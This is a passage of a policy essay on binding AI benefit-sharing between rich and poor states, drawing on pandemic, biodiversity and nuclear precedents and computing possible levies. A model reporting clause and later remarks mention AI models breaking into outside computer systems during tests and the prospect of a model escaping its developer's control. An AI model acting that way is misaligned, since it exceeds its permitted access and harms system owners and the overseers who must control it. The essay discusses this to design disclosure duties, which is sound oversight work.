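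Meanwhile, companies may get the samples another way. The United States left the negotiations in January 2025, when it announced its withdrawal from WHO. It has since signed health agreements with 14 African countries and drawn up a model agreement for sharing specimens, cited in a paper on the annex by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF 2026). If American laboratories can get African samples directly and pass them to American companies, those companies will have less need to sign a contract with WHO. The African countries would have weakened their own negotiating position in Geneva, although a poor government that needs money for its clinics now may have had little choice.

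### Genetic data that anyone can download

Companies also use genetic material from plants, animals and microbes to develop medicines, cosmetics and seeds. Under the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, each country controls access to the genetic resources on its territory. Under the Nagoya Protocol of 2010, which has more than 140 parties, a company that wants a sample normally needs the country's consent and an agreement on how to share the benefits. The company's home state must also check that users on its territory obtained their samples legally.

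Bargaining over access to a species can work when a company has no alternative source. Rooibos tea comes from a shrub that farmers grow commercially only in South Africa, where the law requires benefit-sharing. In 2019 the rooibos industry agreed to pay Khoi and San communities, whose ancestors discovered the plant's uses, 1.5% of the price farmers receive. Most species are less useful for bargaining because they live in several countries, and a company can choose the country with the easiest terms.

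Gene sequencing then weakened even the stronger cases. Scientists publish organisms' genetic sequences in public databases, so a company can use them without a physical sample or anyone's permission. Developing countries wanted payment for this use as well. In November 2024 the Convention's members created the Cali Fund, which began work in February 2025. At least half of its money is meant for indigenous peoples and local communities.

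The members asked larger companies that benefit from such data to pay the fund 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue each year. A company counts as larger if it passes two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. But the members wrote that these companies "should" contribute, and they called the rates indicative.

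The fund's designers mentioned a possible income of $1 billion a year. By October 2026, three companies had paid a total of $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The British firm Prozomix gave $5,000, the Belgian firm E-BIOM $1,085 and the British firm TierraViva AI $1,000. Two others had pledged $3,571. A single company with $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit would owe $50,000 a year under either rate, about seven times what the fund had received in total.

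Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told the news agency AFP that a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors don't. Pakhi Das, a policy adviser at an environmental group, knew of no country with a law, or even a bill, that encourages payment. Companies also worry about paying twice, once to the fund and again to a country that does not recognise the first payment.

The pharmaceutical industry objects to the scheme itself. Its international federation argues that the fund overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use genetic data to discover medicines. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports that the federation has also lobbied for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. The complaint about overlap is reasonable, since a company may already have paid for a physical sample of the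 same organism. But it only justifies deducting one payment from the other, and doesn't explain why almost nobody pays anything.

The members met again in Yerevan in October 2026. According to a letter from the COP17 Presidency, *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, ministers had to consider whether a company should pay on its whole revenue or only on products that use the data. The president's draft decision, CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, put off this question, kept the indicative rates and supported temporary certificates for companies that pay. It also let the fund make payments before the members agree on a permanent formula, provided the fund first reaches $150 million, more than 21,000 times what it had received. Countries approved all the major texts in Yerevan, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17*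 (2026), but the fund was still nearly empty.

Governments could make certificates valuable to companies by tying them to things that companies need and governments control. A country could refuse to approve a medicine or grant a patent until the company showed that it had paid, or accept a certificate as proof that the company owed nothing more under national law.

### What the owners needed

| Scheme | Who has to share, and under what instrument | What the owner receives | What happens if the owner refuses | Result by late 2026 |
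|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed technology, 1982 | Mining companies, by contract under a treaty | A site that treaty members recognise | No contract, but a home state may license the company instead | States dropped the duty before it took effect |
| TRIPS Article 66.2 | Developed states, by treaty; companies owe nothing | Whatever incentive its government offers | Nothing for the company; a possible WTO complaint against a state that offers no incentives | Hundreds of reported programmes, little proof of transfer |
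| Influenza framework | Recipients of viruses, by contract with WHO | Virus samples | The network can stop supplying it | $350 million, and about 11% of future pandemic vaccine |
| Pandemic Agreement | Manufacturers that take part, by contract under a treaty | Samples and genetic sequences | Not yet settled | Not in force |
| Nagoya Protocol | Users of samples, under national law and contracts | Samples, and legal permission to use them | The country can refuse access | Separate deals, such as the one on rooibos |
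| Cali Fund | Nobody; a non-binding decision asks companies to pay | A certificate of uncertain legal value | Nothing | $7,085 |

Whether owners of technology share it has depended more on whether they need something from the other side than on the strength of their legal duty. Article 66.2 of the TRIPS Agreement is binding but has produced little. Companies pay $28 million a year under WHO's influenza framework, which cannot bind them, because vaccine makers need viruses from WHO's network. Rooibos companies likewise need a plant from South Africa. Users of genetic databases have less reason to share because they need nothing from the countries where the organisms live.

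But legal control over a resource gives little bargaining power if the owner of the technology can get the resource elsewhere. The Seabed Authority could legally grant the secure right to a site that mining companies wanted, but it lost its bargaining power because the richest states offered licences of their own. Indonesia had a stronger position with a single virus because nobody could provide a substitute for a current sample of the strain that was killing Indonesians.

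Owners are also more likely to keep sharing if they repeatedly need something from the other side. Developed countries needed the poorest members to sign TRIPS only once, so those members had nothing left to withhold when the technology did not arrive. A vaccine maker has to go back to the network whenever the virus changes, so it has a reason to keep paying.

Low cost surely helps explain why influenza companies share. The $28 million is a small expense in an influenza vaccine market worth several billion dollars a year, and the companies owe the donated doses only in a pandemic. The seabed companies probably had more to lose. But the Cali Fund asks for only one dollar in every thousand of revenue, and almost no company pays it, so a low price does not seem to be enough when refusal has no consequences. This inference is reasonable but not proven, because there are so few cases and no pandemic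 has yet tested the influenza contracts.

Withholding something that others need also harms people. While Indonesia withheld its virus samples, scientists everywhere knew less about a virus that might have caused a pandemic, and Indonesians were among those most at risk. A health ministry that wants AI models for its hospitals would first have to find something that developers need, and then consider who would suffer if it refused to supply it.

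### Companies that shared without an obvious need

The best counterexample is the Medicines Patent Pool, which the UN-backed health agency Unitaid founded in 2010. The pool asks companies for voluntary licences and passes them on to makers of cheap generic drugs. It has signed agreements with 23 patent holders, covering 13 HIV drugs and treatments for hepatitis C, tuberculosis, cancer and other diseases (Medicines Patent Pool, 2026). The pool's *From innovation to access* reports that an estimated 26 million people in 129 low- and middle-income countries have access to an HIV treatment that these licences made possible. None of the other schemes has been shown to have benefited as many people.

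The patients control nothing that a drug company needs. However, companies sell few expensive drugs in the poorest countries, so a licence limited to those markets costs them little, and some licences earn royalties. The pool cannot compel companies to share, but they faced some pressure because governments can issue a compulsory licence if a company refuses, and India already had a large generic industry that could use one. The pool's record suggests that owners will share voluntarily if they can keep their profitable markets and stand to improve their reputations.

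Others have given voluntarily on a smaller scale. The influenza framework does not require research institutions to give anything, but 29 of the 76 that signed contracts offered to contribute, mostly by training laboratory staff. The three companies that paid into the Cali Fund were not obliged to pay. The size of such gifts depends on the giver. A university can easily provide laboratory training, but a fund that needs $150 million cannot rely on gifts of $5,000.

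### Whether the language of solidarity mattered

These results do not seem to depend on whether a text mentions solidarity. Neither Article 66.2 nor the model influenza contract uses the word, and their records are very different. The Pandemic Agreement lists solidarity among its guiding principles, but negotiators have argued about contracts and shipping forms for more than a year since its adoption, and the principle has not settled any of those arguments.

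"Common heritage" was a more ambitious phrase than "solidarity" and had more lasting effects. Without it there would probably be no Seabed Authority, no sites reserved for developing countries and no agreed basis for objecting to the American permits. But the duty to transfer technology did not survive the industrial states' refusal to join, even though the phrase remains in the Convention unchanged.

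Appeals to fairness may matter most at the start. Indonesia stopped sending samples because it thought the exchange was unfair, and other developing countries supported it for the same reason. Diplomats had heard such complaints about vaccines for years but began negotiating a contract only after the samples stopped.

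## Ways to make AI sharing binding between unequal states

A government can turn its health ministry's request for AI into a legal claim in four main ways. It can join a treaty that developers' home states implement through licences. It can buy through an international body that signs enforceable contracts with developers. It can keep a model off its market until the developer meets the government's conditions. Or it can rely on a promise that a developer has written into its constitution or into a contract with an independent fund.

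| Route | Who could bring a claim | What the developer receives | What poorer states can use | How the home state could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with licences | Other members, against the home state | A licence, and one set of rules across the members | Votes, and their consent to inspections | Stay out, or withdraw |
| Contract with an international body | The body, and the hospitals if the contract names them | Customers in many countries after one negotiation | Joint orders, data, electricity | Forbid the developer to supply the model |
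| Condition on market access | The regulator that set it | Permission to sell | Their markets, if they act together | Threaten tariffs or restrict chips |
| The company's own commitment | The fund that signed the contract, or some shareholders | Goodwill now, for a payment it may never owe | Very little | Tax the money first, or stop payments with sanctions |

### A treaty that governments enforce through licences

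*International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews a range of proposals and recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty". Governments' AI safety institutes would set a threshold for training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The institutes would examine each model above the threshold during development, with access to its inner workings. If they found the risk unacceptable, the developer's home state would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management.

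The review also describes a plan by Robert Trager and others, in which companies would need a licence to train a model above the threshold and cloud providers could refuse service to anyone without one. A home state could use these licences to apply its treaty obligations to developers, requiring them to report dangerous findings and to reserve some computing capacity for public hospitals abroad. It could suspend the licence of a developer that refused, and if the state did nothing, other treaty members could hold it responsible.

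The ministry's government would have to negotiate for those conditions, because the recommended treaty contains no duty to share models or money. The review treats global inequality as outside its scope, but it cites a proposal for regional safety institutes to help states that cannot audit models themselves.

The treaty could grade its duties by capacity, as climate law does:

- Every member would name a contact point, protect the information it receives and report incidents.
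- Members above a certain national income would also train foreign testers and pay into a common fund, whether or not they had an AI industry.
- Members that license a developer above the threshold would also pass on its safety findings and secure the capacity for hospitals.

Belfield takes the nuclear agreements as his model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, but under its statute it must also "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". He proposes an AI agency with the same two tasks, supported by a Secure Chips Agreement. Members of the agreement would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that follow the agency's rules. Chips go out of date within a few years, so buyers would have to keep complying to get new ones. The agreement would need only a few members, because the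 supply chain runs through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

The ministry could not use this pressure, because the United States and its allies control the chips. The threat of losing them could make a small country accept inspections, but it could not make the United States share a model. Belfield acknowledges that critics may call the arrangement unfair, as they do the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which divides states into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not.

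The nuclear agreements also show how promises to share can end up weaker than controls. Under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses, but the article sets no amount. IAEA members pay for inspections through compulsory dues, while technical help for poorer members depends mainly on voluntary contributions. An AI treaty should fund both inspections and help from one compulsory budget.

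Some researchers would start with a framework convention, which sets broad duties and leaves the details to later protocols. They recommend listing the protocols and their dates in advance. States that want benefits should probably insist on more than a date, since the Pandemic Agreement's annex on benefits has been pending since 2025. They could refuse to let the safety duties take effect before the sharing duties do.

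### Contracts that an arbitrator can enforce

WHO's influenza contracts bind vaccine makers without new national law, and an international body could contract with AI developers in the same way. For example, a health agency could collect orders from forty ministries and sign one contract with a developer. The developer would promise named hospitals a stated amount of use for five years at a stated price, and would agree to hand over its safety tests for each new version.

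The contract should send disputes to arbitration. More than 170 states, including the United States and China, have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires national courts to enforce foreign arbitral awards, with a few exceptions. If the developer broke its promise and the agency won damages in arbitration, the agency could collect them through a court in California. The ministry could not do that with a judgment of the International Court of Justice. If the contract also gives the hospitals their own right to claim, they don't have to wait for the agency to act.

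An arbitrator could not protect the hospitals from an order like the one of June 2026, and no developer is likely to promise to break its own country's export law. But the parties can agree in the contract who bears the loss. The developer could have to give a refund, keep providing any older model that the order does not cover, and help with the move to an open-weight model. The agency could also ask the home state to sign a separate letter limiting the grounds on which it will interfere and promising 90 days' notice except in an emergency. Without that letter, this route depends on the home state choosing not to interfere.

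### Market access and the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act binds any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It presumes a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and adds stricter duties for such models.

| What the developer must disclose | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
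| The model's abilities and limits | Companies that build the model into their own products |
| A summary of the training material | The public |
| Serious incidents and possible remedies, for models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require the developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's sale or have the developer withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

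The Act seems to have changed what developers do, though perhaps not as the EU hoped. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI published a new safety framework in May 2026 to comply with a California law and the code of practice under the EU Act. The group calls it a "watered-down version" of OpenAI's older voluntary framework, which also covers models used only internally. Not For Private Gain campaigns for stricter control of OpenAI, so it is not a neutral source, but a company that must satisfy a regulator has a reason to promise no more than the law requires.

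The Act also generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This gap matters after the break-ins of 2026 because the Act may not cover some incidents during tests.

None of these duties gives the ministry a claim, because developers owe them to the EU's regulators, customers and public. But Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have signed an arrangement that protects it. The ministry's government could ask for such an arrangement, though the Commission may still decide that an exchange is unnecessary.

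If the ministry sets its own conditions for buying a model, it could ask for the documentation that the developer has already prepared for the EU. This would add little work for the developer, and the ministry would not need hundreds of officials to design its own rules.

Developers sometimes stay out of even the EU's market. Meta kept one of its more capable open models out of the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. Small countries that adopt common conditions would therefore also have to agree that none of them will exempt a developer from those conditions.

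A developer's home state may retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. A modest disclosure rule that treats all developers alike would be easier to defend than a special charge on American companies, but a country that depends on exports to the United States might still drop it.

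### Promises inside the company

A developer can also bind itself. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a contract under which a company would give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. The company would sign the contract with a "distributor", an outside body that would receive and spend the money. The distributor could sue if the company did not pay, but the ministry could sue only if the contract gave recipients that right.

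O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that companies might accept the promise because it would cost them little unless they became extraordinarily rich, and could improve their relations with employees, customers and governments. They also propose that companies make small payments before any real windfall. These payments would test the system and make it harder for a company to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

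A clause in a company's constitution is less secure than a contract with an outsider, because the people who control the company can change it. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the directors, while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. If the company added a duty to supply public hospitals to its constitution, the founders and directors could probably remove it later.

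OpenAI's history shows the danger that a company will change its promise to share profits. O'Keefe and colleagues cited OpenAI's profit cap as a possible model for a windfall promise. At the time, the cap limited OpenAI's first investors to one hundred times their investment, and the excess was to go to its nonprofit. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's restructuring removed the cap. The nonprofit instead received shares now worth close to $200 billion. OpenAI made this change just as investors had begun to expect very large profits. A company that had not started as a charity could probably have done the same without bargaining with state attorneys general.

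The nonprofit can still give generously. Fortune (2026) reports that it committed $25 billion to health and other causes in October 2025 but set no time frame. A signed contract with payment dates would at least let a distributor know when a payment was late.

### What poorer states can offer or withhold

Most poor countries have no single resource that AI developers need as badly as vaccine makers need influenza viruses, but they have several weaker bargaining assets.

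**Electricity and land** may be the best of these. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, mostly to computing power and infrastructure. A country with cheap, reliable power could let a developer build a data center in return for a fixed share of its computing time. The developer would keep needing the electricity, so the country would keep its leverage after signing. But the ministry's country has clinics with four hours of power a day, and its citizens might reasonably ask why a data center should come first. The project might also need American permission to import the chips.

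A country can bargain with its data if it supplies the data gradually. Its hospitals might offer carefully anonymised records, or recordings in languages that models handle badly. If they publish everything at once, developers can take it without paying, as companies do with genetic sequences. A yearly contract for new data would preserve some bargaining power, though patients should have a say in the contract.

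Minerals give less leverage over AI than their importance suggests. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, restricted exports in 2025 to raise the price. Such a restriction would hurt battery makers long before it affected software companies, and other countries would pay the higher price too.

Poorer countries' votes matter to the home states of AI developers, not to the developers. If Britain wants wide support for its Manchester Compact, poorer countries can make their support conditional on a duty to share safety findings. They should negotiate as a group, because the home state needs many supporters but can usually do without any particular one.

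### What a levy would raise and who would get it

Anthropic's accounts show how much depends on the wording of a levy. The suggested company contribution to the Cali Fund for genetic data is 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that Anthropic's larger customers contributed $26.1 billion, or 74%, of its revenue in the year to September 2026. Total revenue was therefore about $35.3 billion, and a 0.1% levy on it would raise about $35.3 million.

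Anthropic would owe nothing under a levy on profits, since it had an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. If developers could choose between a rate on profits and a rate on revenue, Anthropic would choose the rate on profits. An AI levy should therefore require payment on revenue, at least while developers spend most of what they earn on growth.

Anthropic could easily afford the revenue charge. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, seventeen times the yearly charge. The charge would also grow quickly with revenue. Quarterly revenue rose from $4.73 billion at the start of the year, according to Fortune (2026), to $16.95 billion in the third quarter, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). At that latest pace, the charge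 would raise $68 million a year.

A charge on the profits of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would raise very different amounts depending on how profit is defined. Alphabet's operating income was almost the same in the second and third quarters of 2026, at $40.8 billion and $40.6 billion. Its net income fell from $112.1 billion, according to Verdict, to $26.5 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Most of the second quarter's net income evidently came from outside its ordinary business. A 1% charge on net income would have fallen from $1.12 billion to $265 million in three months, while a 1% charge on operating income would have stayed at about $400 million.

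Drafters would also have to decide which revenue counts. Alphabet earns most of its money from services such as search, many of which it ran long before it sold chatbots. A 0.1% share of its third-quarter revenue would be $128 million if all revenue counted, but $31 million if only cloud revenue did.

O'Keefe and colleagues offer an illustrative schedule for a windfall. It works like income tax, so each rate applies only to the profits within its band.

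| Yearly profit before tax, as a share of the world economy | Share of that band the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If the world economy is worth roughly $120 trillion a year, a company would start to owe payments once its annual profit passed $120 billion. That is more than three times Anthropic's revenue over the past year, so Anthropic would again owe nothing. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues could place only Saudi Aramco above the first band. Alphabet has since joined it, with net income of $138.6 billion in the second and third quarters of 2026 alone. If Alphabet had signed such a clause, it would owe at least 1% of the $18.6 billion above the threshold, or $186 million.

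O’Keefe and colleagues leave open whether states should receive equal shares, shares by population or more if they are poorer. One possible formula limits eligibility to poor countries, then divides half of the money equally among them and half by population:

*A state's payment = fund × (½ ÷ number of eligible states + ½ × the state's share of their total population)*

If there were 40 eligible states with a billion people between them, the ministry's country, with 30 million people, would receive 2.75% of the fund. The table applies the formula to Anthropic's levy of $35.3 million and to an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, in which a company earns $5 trillion in 2060 and owes $488 billion.

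| State | Population | From Anthropic's levy | Per person | From the 2060 windfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small island state | 1 million | $459,000 | 46 cents | $6.3 billion |
| The ministry's country | 30 million | $971,000 | 3 cents | $13.4 billion |
| Large state | 150 million | $3.1 million | 2 cents | $42.7 billion |

The half of the fund that is divided equally strongly favours small states, which have to pay for a testing office however small they are. A large state would probably want less of the fund to be divided equally.

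If the ministry divided its $971,000 among 200 hospitals, each would get about $4,900 a year, enough for 20 ChatGPT subscriptions at January 2025 prices. The Cali Fund's rate is too low to pay for much AI, even if a leading developer pays in full. If Anthropic paid 1% of its revenue, the ministry's country would receive $9.7 million, which could pay for a national team of engineers and testers. A windfall schedule might never pay anything, but if it did, it would pay far more.

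A fund could also bypass governments. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a trust that would pay a basic income to the world's poorest people first. This makes sense for a fund of hundreds of billions of dollars, but not for one so small that each person would get three cents, because sending the money would cost more than that.

The ministry may prefer to receive computing capacity instead of money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that giving people technology can avoid some of the conditions and distortions that come with foreign aid. However, Anthropic told investors that it pays "significantly more" for computing power on short contracts than under its long-term deals, so providing capacity could cost the developer more than its cash value suggests. A treaty could let each developer choose between giving money and giving capacity, at a fixed exchange rate.

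### A model clause on safety findings

Money for testers would be of limited use without anything for them to read. The following clause could go into a treaty that works through licences:

> (1) A "serious safety finding" is evidence that a model has entered or disabled other people's computer systems without permission, is able to do so, or has escaped its developer's control. (2) A licensed developer shall review, within 14 days, every test in which a model could act on outside systems. It shall report a serious safety finding to its licensing authority within 48 hours of discovering it. (3) The authority shall send the finding to every Party's contact point within a further 48 hours. (4) The authority may omit details that would help an attacker or reveal a model's weights, but it shall always describe the danger, the systems at risk and the steps that would protect them. (5) Any Party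 may ask a standing panel of three experts to review an omission. The panel shall see the full finding and decide within 14 days, and its decision shall bind the authority. (6) The authority shall release the omitted details after 90 days unless the panel extends the period. The Parties shall review this article every two years.

Under this clause, other governments would have known of Anthropic's three break-ins by 28 July 2026, only two days before the company published them. The duty to review tests would have made a much larger difference, because the earliest break-in happened in April and a warning would have gone out within 18 days of the test instead of about three months later.

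The clause contains no general exception for commercial secrets, because companies would use one to hide embarrassing failures. The 90-day limit follows a common practice among security researchers, who often give a software maker that long to fix a flaw before publishing it.

Home states would resist paragraph 5 most. The United States is unlikely to show an international panel a software flaw that its intelligence agencies consider sensitive. A weaker version could let the panel see a written summary and recommend disclosure. The ministry should accept that compromise if necessary, since paragraph 4 would still give it the information its hospitals need most urgently.

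### Will the leading states join?

The United States probably won't bind itself to share AI soon, given its rejection of global AI governance. *International Agreements on AI Safety* considers both the United States and China necessary for an effective treaty. A pause would need both, because a developer in one country could overtake those that had stopped in another. Sharing can help even if some states don't take part. If Britain alone promised to pass on its institute's findings about American models, the ministry receiving them would benefit whatever China did.

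A treaty that satisfied both powers would be hard to design in any case. The nuclear model relies on chip controls. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which mostly Chinese institutions wrote, treats export controls as a threat to cooperation and calls for a system centred on the UN. Belfield himself thinks an agency made up of American allies, without China, is more likely. That agency could still share with poor countries, but they might have to accept controls that many of them dislike.

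The other routes can start without the leading states, because a developer can sign a contract, or a group of buyers can set conditions, before any treaty exists. The developer's home state can still interfere with both, so these routes reduce but do not end the ministry's dependence on Washington or Beijing.

### Will sharing spread dangerous abilities?

The nuclear agreements support this objection. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear test, and called the explosion peaceful. Once a country has the equipment, a promise about its use may not be enough.

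Developers cannot take back a model's weights once they share them, just as Canada could not take back the reactor it supplied. A treaty should therefore not require developers to share the weights of models with dangerous abilities, even if that leaves the ministry dependent on a supplier. It could require more sharing of warnings, supervised access and narrow medical models, which carry less risk.

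### Do graded duties reward inaction?

If only states with frontier developers have to share, a government might avoid the duty by not having any, and a poor country might neglect its own engineers to remain eligible for help. The first worry is implausible, because no government would give up a company with $35 billion in revenue to avoid a $35 million levy. A rich country without developers is a more serious problem, so contributions to the common fund should depend on national income as well as on AI companies.

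Sharp thresholds could still encourage developers to train models just below the limit, particularly as better methods let them do more with less computing power. O'Keefe and colleagues avoid a sudden jump in payments by applying each higher rate only to the profits above its threshold. For licences, the safety institutes could revise the threshold regularly and add tests of what a model can do.

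Recipients should have duties too, but the treaty should reward effort rather than wealth. A country could receive its equal share only in years when it staffed its contact point and reported incidents. If its income rose, the payments it received should shrink gradually over several years, so that it never lost more in aid than it gained by training engineers.
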